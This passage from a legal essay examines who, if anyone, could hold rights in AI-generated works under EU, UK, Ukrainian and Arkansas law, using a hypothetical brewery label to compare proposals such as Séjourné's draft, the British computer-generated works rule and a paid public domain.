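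The US Copyright Office is stricter about prompts. In February 2023 it refused to protect the individual Midjourney images in the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* because the user's prompts were too far removed from the finished pictures. It has also compared prompts to instructions for a commissioned artist. Hugenholtz replies that this distance shrinks when a user answers each draft with new prompts, selects the best version and edits it. Renoir's case partly supports him, since Renoir became an author by giving instructions and asking for changes. But Guino was a human with his own artistic personality, and Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier warn against treating a machine as his equivalent.

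It is less clear whether selection alone is enough. Hugenholtz believes choices in the final stage can sometimes make the whole production original. Suppose someone runs the prompt "sunset over the sea" 300 times and keeps one picture. Her choice, however tasteful, leaves no trace in the picture, which would look the same if it had been the first result. On Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier's approach, the choice should therefore not count. If she selects and arranges twelve sunsets for a calendar, she has a better claim to the calendar as a whole, but she still could not stop others from copying a single sunset.

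The hardest case for a human claimant is a text by an agent, an AI system that carries out a long task without instructions at every step. Suppose a publisher asks an agent for a guide to the Danube. The agent chooses the route, the structure and every sentence, and the publisher prints the text unread. The publisher has contributed only a genre and a subject, which are ideas, so the text fails the third step of the Commission study's test. The researchers excluded output that nobody conceives or edits creatively, though they did not expect fully autonomous creation soon. If the publisher rewrites half the chapters, she can claim copyright in her changes.

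In October 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, a paper about a famous logic problem. One of Anthropic's models had found the core algorithm without human input. Copyright would not cover the algorithm even if a mathematician had discovered it, because international copyright treaties exclude mathematical concepts and methods as such. Anyone may use the algorithm and explain it in their own words.

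Copyright could cover the text of such a paper, including its explanations and examples, to the extent that human authors made creative choices in writing it. They can have copyright in their account of a machine's discovery, just as a biologist can in her description of a beetle. If a model also wrote the text and researchers only corrected its errors, other people could probably copy the wording as freely as the mathematics.

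## Who could hold rights in AI-generated works

If nobody made the creative choices in a work, it has no author from whom anyone could acquire the rights, so lawmakers have to choose an owner or accept that the work has none.

Suppose a brewery commissions a label from a freelance illustrator. She types "a fox drinking beer in the snow" into an image generator and sends the brewery the first result. The brewery prints it on 50,000 bottles, and a rival copies the label. The illustrator, the brewery and the image generator's provider all claim rights in the picture, although none of them made the creative choices that the EU's originality test requires.

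### The person who prepares and publishes

Séjourné's draft of April 2020 would have given the rights to "the person who prepares and publishes a work lawfully". The illustrator prepared the picture and the brewery published it, so neither clearly met both conditions. A court could hold that the brewery prepared the picture by commissioning it, or that the illustrator published it by handing it over, but neither is a natural reading of the words. If the illustrator had first posted the picture on her own website, she would have met both conditions, and the brewery would have needed her permission.

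The provider could have relied on the exception for designers who had expressly reserved the use of the work, probably by adding a sentence to its terms of service. The reservation would have kept the rights from the user without clearly giving them to the designer, because Séjourné did not say who would then own the picture. If every large provider had added such a sentence, the exception would have replaced the rule, which is a good reason for Maurel's proposal to delete the exception.

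The draft also didn't say how long the rights would last, and without an author, the term can't be counted from the author's death. For anonymous works, EU law counts 70 years from lawful publication, and lawmakers could have done the same for AI-generated works. EU law also gives a 25-year right to people who publish previously unpublished works after the copyright has expired. Like Séjourné's rule, this rewards people for publishing works they did not write.

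An advantage of Séjourné's rule is that anyone who wants a licence can see who published a picture, but not who typed the prompt. However, a person who publishes a forgotten manuscript makes something scarce available. An image generator can produce a thousand pictures in an afternoon, and the rule would have given the most rights to whoever uploaded the most.

### The person who created the work lawfully

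Under the clause that Parliament adopted in October 2020, any rights should go only to natural or legal persons who created the work lawfully. Publishing the label no longer gives the brewery a claim, and the provider can no longer reserve the label's use. The illustrator has no claim either, because she did not create the picture in the copyright sense. If she had, the label would be an AI-assisted work and she would own the copyright under the ordinary rules. Read strictly, the clause allows rights only in works that already have an owner under those rules.

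It is also unclear how a legal person could create anything, since Parliament had just tied originality to a natural person. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier state that a company cannot be an author. They reject any analogy with the American rule on works made for hire, because no human has first created the output.

Members may have used "created" loosely, to cover anyone who has a work produced, in which case the brewery would again have a claim. More probably, the clause confuses creating a work with receiving rights in it. It resembles Voss's amendment, which was about who may receive rights, and companies can receive them.

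Parliament may also have been thinking of rights other than copyright, since the clause refers only to "rights". In *Artificial Intelligence* (1 October 2020), Séjourné's own group, Renew Europe, said that autonomously generated works "should be eligible for protection". A company can be the first holder of some related rights, but the resolution does not name any such right for artistic works.

The clause adds that the copyright holder must have given permission for any protected material used, unless an exception applies. This is easy to apply if the illustrator uploads another person's photograph of a fox and has the system rework it. It is much harder if "used" includes the millions of pictures on which the provider trained its model. EU law has exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, but rightsholders can opt out of the one that covers commercial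 use. Case C-250/25, on how that exception applies to AI, is still pending before the Court of Justice.

The illustrator cannot inspect the training data, so she could lose her rights because of something the provider did. If she did, the photographers would gain little, and the rival brewery would gain most because it could go on copying the label.

### The British rule for computer-generated works

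Since 1988, the United Kingdom has had an ownership rule for works without a human author. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made the "arrangements necessary" for creating it. Protection lasts 50 years. When Lord Young of Graffham introduced the bill in 1987, he called it the first copyright legislation anywhere to deal specifically with artificial intelligence.

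The law firm RPC, in *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*, expects the "author" of generative AI output usually to be the person who enters the prompt, which for the brewery's fox label would be the illustrator. But the brewery ordered and paid for the label, and the provider trained and runs the system, so each also arranged something necessary. In *Nova v. Mazooma* (2006), a case about a computer pool game, the High Court treated the programmer, not the player, as the author of the images on the screen. The provider could cite that ruling, although the programmer had drawn the balls and the table himself and nobody at the provider drew the fox.

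The British rule works better than Séjourné's in some ways. It covers unpublished works, sets a fixed term, and lets companies qualify, since a company can make the arrangements for a work even if it cannot create one. Its main defect is that the work must also be original. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier report that the British government sees a contradiction in this, because originality depends on human qualities and the rule applies only where no human is the author. It is doubtful that any work can satisfy both conditions.

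In March 2026, the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* proposed to abolish this protection and keep copyright for AI-assisted works. Most people who answered the question in its consultation supported abolition. The government found minimal evidence that anyone actively uses the protection or that it affects creativity. This is weaker evidence against the protection than it seems, because for most of the rule's history computers produced few works that anyone wanted to copy. But supporters of the rule could make their case in the consultation, and they did not persuade the government. Abolition requires legislation, and in July 2026 Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier still described it as planned.

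### Existing related rights

A performer's right requires a human performance, so nobody acquires one in a synthetic voice. Other related rights reward investment, and on a literal reading they could cover AI output. If the brewery had published an AI-generated jingle, it might claim to be a record producer. In the EU, record producers can stop others from copying a recording for 70 years after publication, and film producers have a similar right for 50 years. Neither right covers a still picture, so they would not settle the dispute over the label.

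Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier recommend excluding purely synthetic material from producers' rights. They argue that these rights reward firms for bringing human creation to the market, and that automated generation does not involve the kind of investment the law is meant to encourage. The first reason is hard to reconcile with the producer's right in a recording of birdsong, which involves no human creation either. The second is more convincing, since recording birdsong requires someone to carry microphones into a forest and wait, while generating a jingle may cost a few cents. The German scholars Matthias Leistner and R. Jussen, whom they cite, suggest that lawmakers could add an express requirement of substantial investment. This would exclude cheaply generated jingles without requiring every recording to contain a human work.

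The dispute is also about royalties. Producers' rights can give their holders a share of collectively managed income, such as the levies that compensate for private copying. If suppliers of AI-generated tracks could claim a share, less would remain for people who make music. Record producers told Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier that recordings made without substantial human involvement should not earn money from broadcasting or public performance.

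Press publishers have a right in online news, but it covers only collections made up mainly of journalistic works. A site written almost entirely by AI would probably not qualify.

The EU's database right protects a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting data for 15 years. Writing a short prompt does not qualify. A firm that generates 100,000 pictures and sorts them into a searchable collection has a better claim, but the Court of Justice held in *British Horseracing Board* (2004) that money spent on creating data does not count as money spent on obtaining it. Even if the firm's claim succeeded, the right would protect the collection against large-scale copying but would not cover individual pictures.

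### A new right for AI output

Ukraine has created a separate (sui generis) right for AI-generated material, and Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier know of no equivalent elsewhere. Article 33 of its December 2022 copyright law covers objects that a computer program generates without a person's direct participation, provided they differ from similar existing objects. This condition is close to the "relative novelty" that Séjourné thought might replace the test of personality, though Ukraine applies it to the separate right and not to copyright. The right arises when the program generates the object and lasts 25 years from the following 1 January. It covers only economic interests, so nobody can demand credit as the creator.

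The law names the program's authors, their successors and the program's lawful users as possible holders of the right. The illustrator is a lawful user, and the provider may be the programmers' successor. Article 33 does not rank them, so the provider's terms of service would probably determine which of them holds the right. The brewery could get the right only by buying it from the holder.

Like the European Parliament in 2020, Ukraine requires respect for the rights in works used to generate the object. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier counter that nobody can reliably prove which works a system used, and that this requirement could make lawful exploitation practically impossible.

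The US state of Arkansas took a simpler approach in 2025, with a law that gives ownership of the output to the person who supplies the input, provided that the output does not infringe existing rights. The illustrator would own the output, but the law does not specify what she could stop others from doing with it, or for how long.

Supporters of a new right argue that people will invest less in what others can copy freely. The EU used this reasoning for its database right in 1996, when lawmakers said that investment in modern databases would not take place without stable and uniform protection. Séjourné also wanted to encourage AI-generated creation. The argument is most plausible for an expensive product, such as an atlas that takes an AI agent weeks to compile and illustrate but that a competitor could copy the day it appears.

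Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier reply that if a user's contribution is large enough to deserve protection, the result will probably qualify as a human creation made with AI. This is often true when the contribution is labour, but not when it is money, because a company can spend heavily on computing without making any creative choices. The Court of Justice does not accept effort as a substitute for originality. The atlas is therefore an example of a real gap, though perhaps a rare one.

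COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, argues in its *Submission to the CSPLA questionnaire on AI-generated outputs* (2025) that no new exclusive right is needed. It maintains that the existing originality test is correct and that output which fails it should stay unprotected. For people whose voice or face AI systems imitate, it recommends stronger personality rights and better enforcement. Imitation is a separate problem from ownership of outputs, since giving a company rights in a recording that clones an actor's voice would not help her stop its use.

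COMMUNIA has the better case for ordinary pictures, texts and songs. People already upload enormous amounts of AI-generated music without any assurance of copyright, so there is little sign that they need a further reward. The database right is not an encouraging precedent either, since the Commission's own 2005 evaluation described its economic impact on database production as unproven. A 2025 study by Nicola Lucchi for Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee also rejected a dedicated right, partly because it could "dilute" the idea of the human author.

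If evidence of a gap emerged, lawmakers could limit a new right to expensive products and to a few years. In a British consultation that the government responded to in 2022, some respondents suggested a term of two to ten years, but many others said they needed more data.

### The public domain

Without a new right, AI-generated works enter the public domain as soon as they are created, and no author holds moral rights in them. A novel normally enters the public domain when its copyright expires, and in France the author's moral rights, such as the right to be named, continue even then.

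The illustrator, the brewery, the provider and the rival may therefore all use the fox. The brewery can still register the label as a trade mark, which need not be original, and stop other brewers from using a confusingly similar one. The provider can restrict by contract what its customers do with pictures, but the contract does not bind a stranger who copies the label from a bottle. French law also allows claims for parasitism, meaning unfair free-riding on another's efforts, but such a claim would seldom help because the claimant must show that the picture has an individual economic value, and anyone could generate a similar fox.

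Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier see a benefit for human creators in limiting copyright to human contributions. A publisher that wants exclusive rights then has a reason to keep hiring people. This should help novelists and film-makers, whose publishers and producers depend on licences and adaptations.

It will help less where the customer does not care about exclusivity. A café, for example, does not mind if the café next door plays the same background music. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier heard that some venues in France already refuse to pay the usual royalty for recorded music because they play only synthetic tracks. For these customers, the lack of rights makes AI-generated music cheaper than human music.

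### A paid public domain

One response would be to charge for using public domain material. Victor Hugo proposed a similar charge for older literature in 1878. In their report for the CSPLA, Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier examine a version for AI-generated works. Nobody would need permission to use them, but anyone who used them publicly would pay a flat fee into a fund for creative work. The fee would apply even to non-commercial public uses, such as a flyer for a scientific conference, but private use would remain free.

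The brewery would pay for the picture of the fox because it put the label before the public, even though the illustrator generated the picture. The charge is meant to make AI-generated pictures less attractive to customers who could have commissioned pictures made by people. Other scholars would charge the AI providers, partly to compensate authors for the use of their work. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier reject this because it could appear to legitimise training on protected works while the legality of that training is still disputed.

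They acknowledge a serious practical problem with their own version. No general rule requires the brewery to reveal that a machine made the fox, so it could avoid the fee by saying that the illustrator drew it. Checking how every work was made before recognising its copyright would conflict with the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which prohibits such formalities. The EU's AI Act requires providers to add machine-readable marks to AI output, but users can remove them, and they don't show how much a human contributed. It is also unclear whether the fee should apply when a person did some work on the picture, but too little for copyright.

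Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier conclude that the scheme is largely unworkable for now and mention it only as a possibility for future legislation. Their caution is justified, because a fee that depends on honesty would mostly fall on honest users and give everyone else another reason to falsely claim a human author.

### The EU's position in 2026

Parliament returned to the question with Voss as rapporteur. Paragraph 25 of the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), which the Legal Affairs Committee tabled on 25 February, says that fully AI-generated content that does not meet the established criteria for copyright "should remain ineligible for copyright protection" and that its public domain status should "be clearly determined". The European Parliament (2026) adopted the paragraph unchanged on 10 March. The vote on the whole resolution was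 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*. Most of the text concerns AI companies' use of protected works, so the vote is weak evidence of support for paragraph 25 in particular.

Taken literally, the first half of the paragraph is circular, since content that does not meet the criteria for copyright is ineligible anyway. Its importance is political, because it reflects a change in Parliament's position. In 2020 Parliament said that works produced autonomously by AI "might not be eligible" and left room for uniform rules in case they were. In 2026 it treated their exclusion as existing law, wanted to keep it, and no longer recommended who should own the rights.

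In the second half, Parliament asked for something new but did not specify who should determine the public domain status, or how. A declaration covering only copyright would not be enough. If a record producer could still claim a related right in an AI-generated song, others would not be free to copy the recording.

The Commission has not proposed the uniform copyright provisions that Parliament conditionally requested in 2020, and the Commission's own study of November 2020 found no urgent need for change. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) answers Parliament's requests by paragraph number but does not mention paragraph 25. It promises a study of AI-generated content, but in response to paragraph 26, which is about output that infringes other people's copyright.

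In June 2026 the American think tank ITIF wrote in its *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026) that the Commission's copyright review might lead to new rules on AI-generated works. A consultation followed from 29 September to 3 November. The European Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis* lists its topics as the use of protected content in AI, online piracy of live events and similar content, payments to performers and music producers, and copyright in scientific research, none of which is about who holds rights in AI output. According to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026), the review could lead to a targeted legislative proposal in early 2027.

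Member states have begun to act on their own. Since October 2025, Italian copyright law has expressly protected works of "human" ingenuity, including those made with AI tools if they result from the author's intellectual work. In July 2026, a French National Assembly report recommended amending France's intellectual property code to exclude fully AI-generated content from copyright. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier consider this unnecessary because the Court of Justice's originality test already excludes such content.
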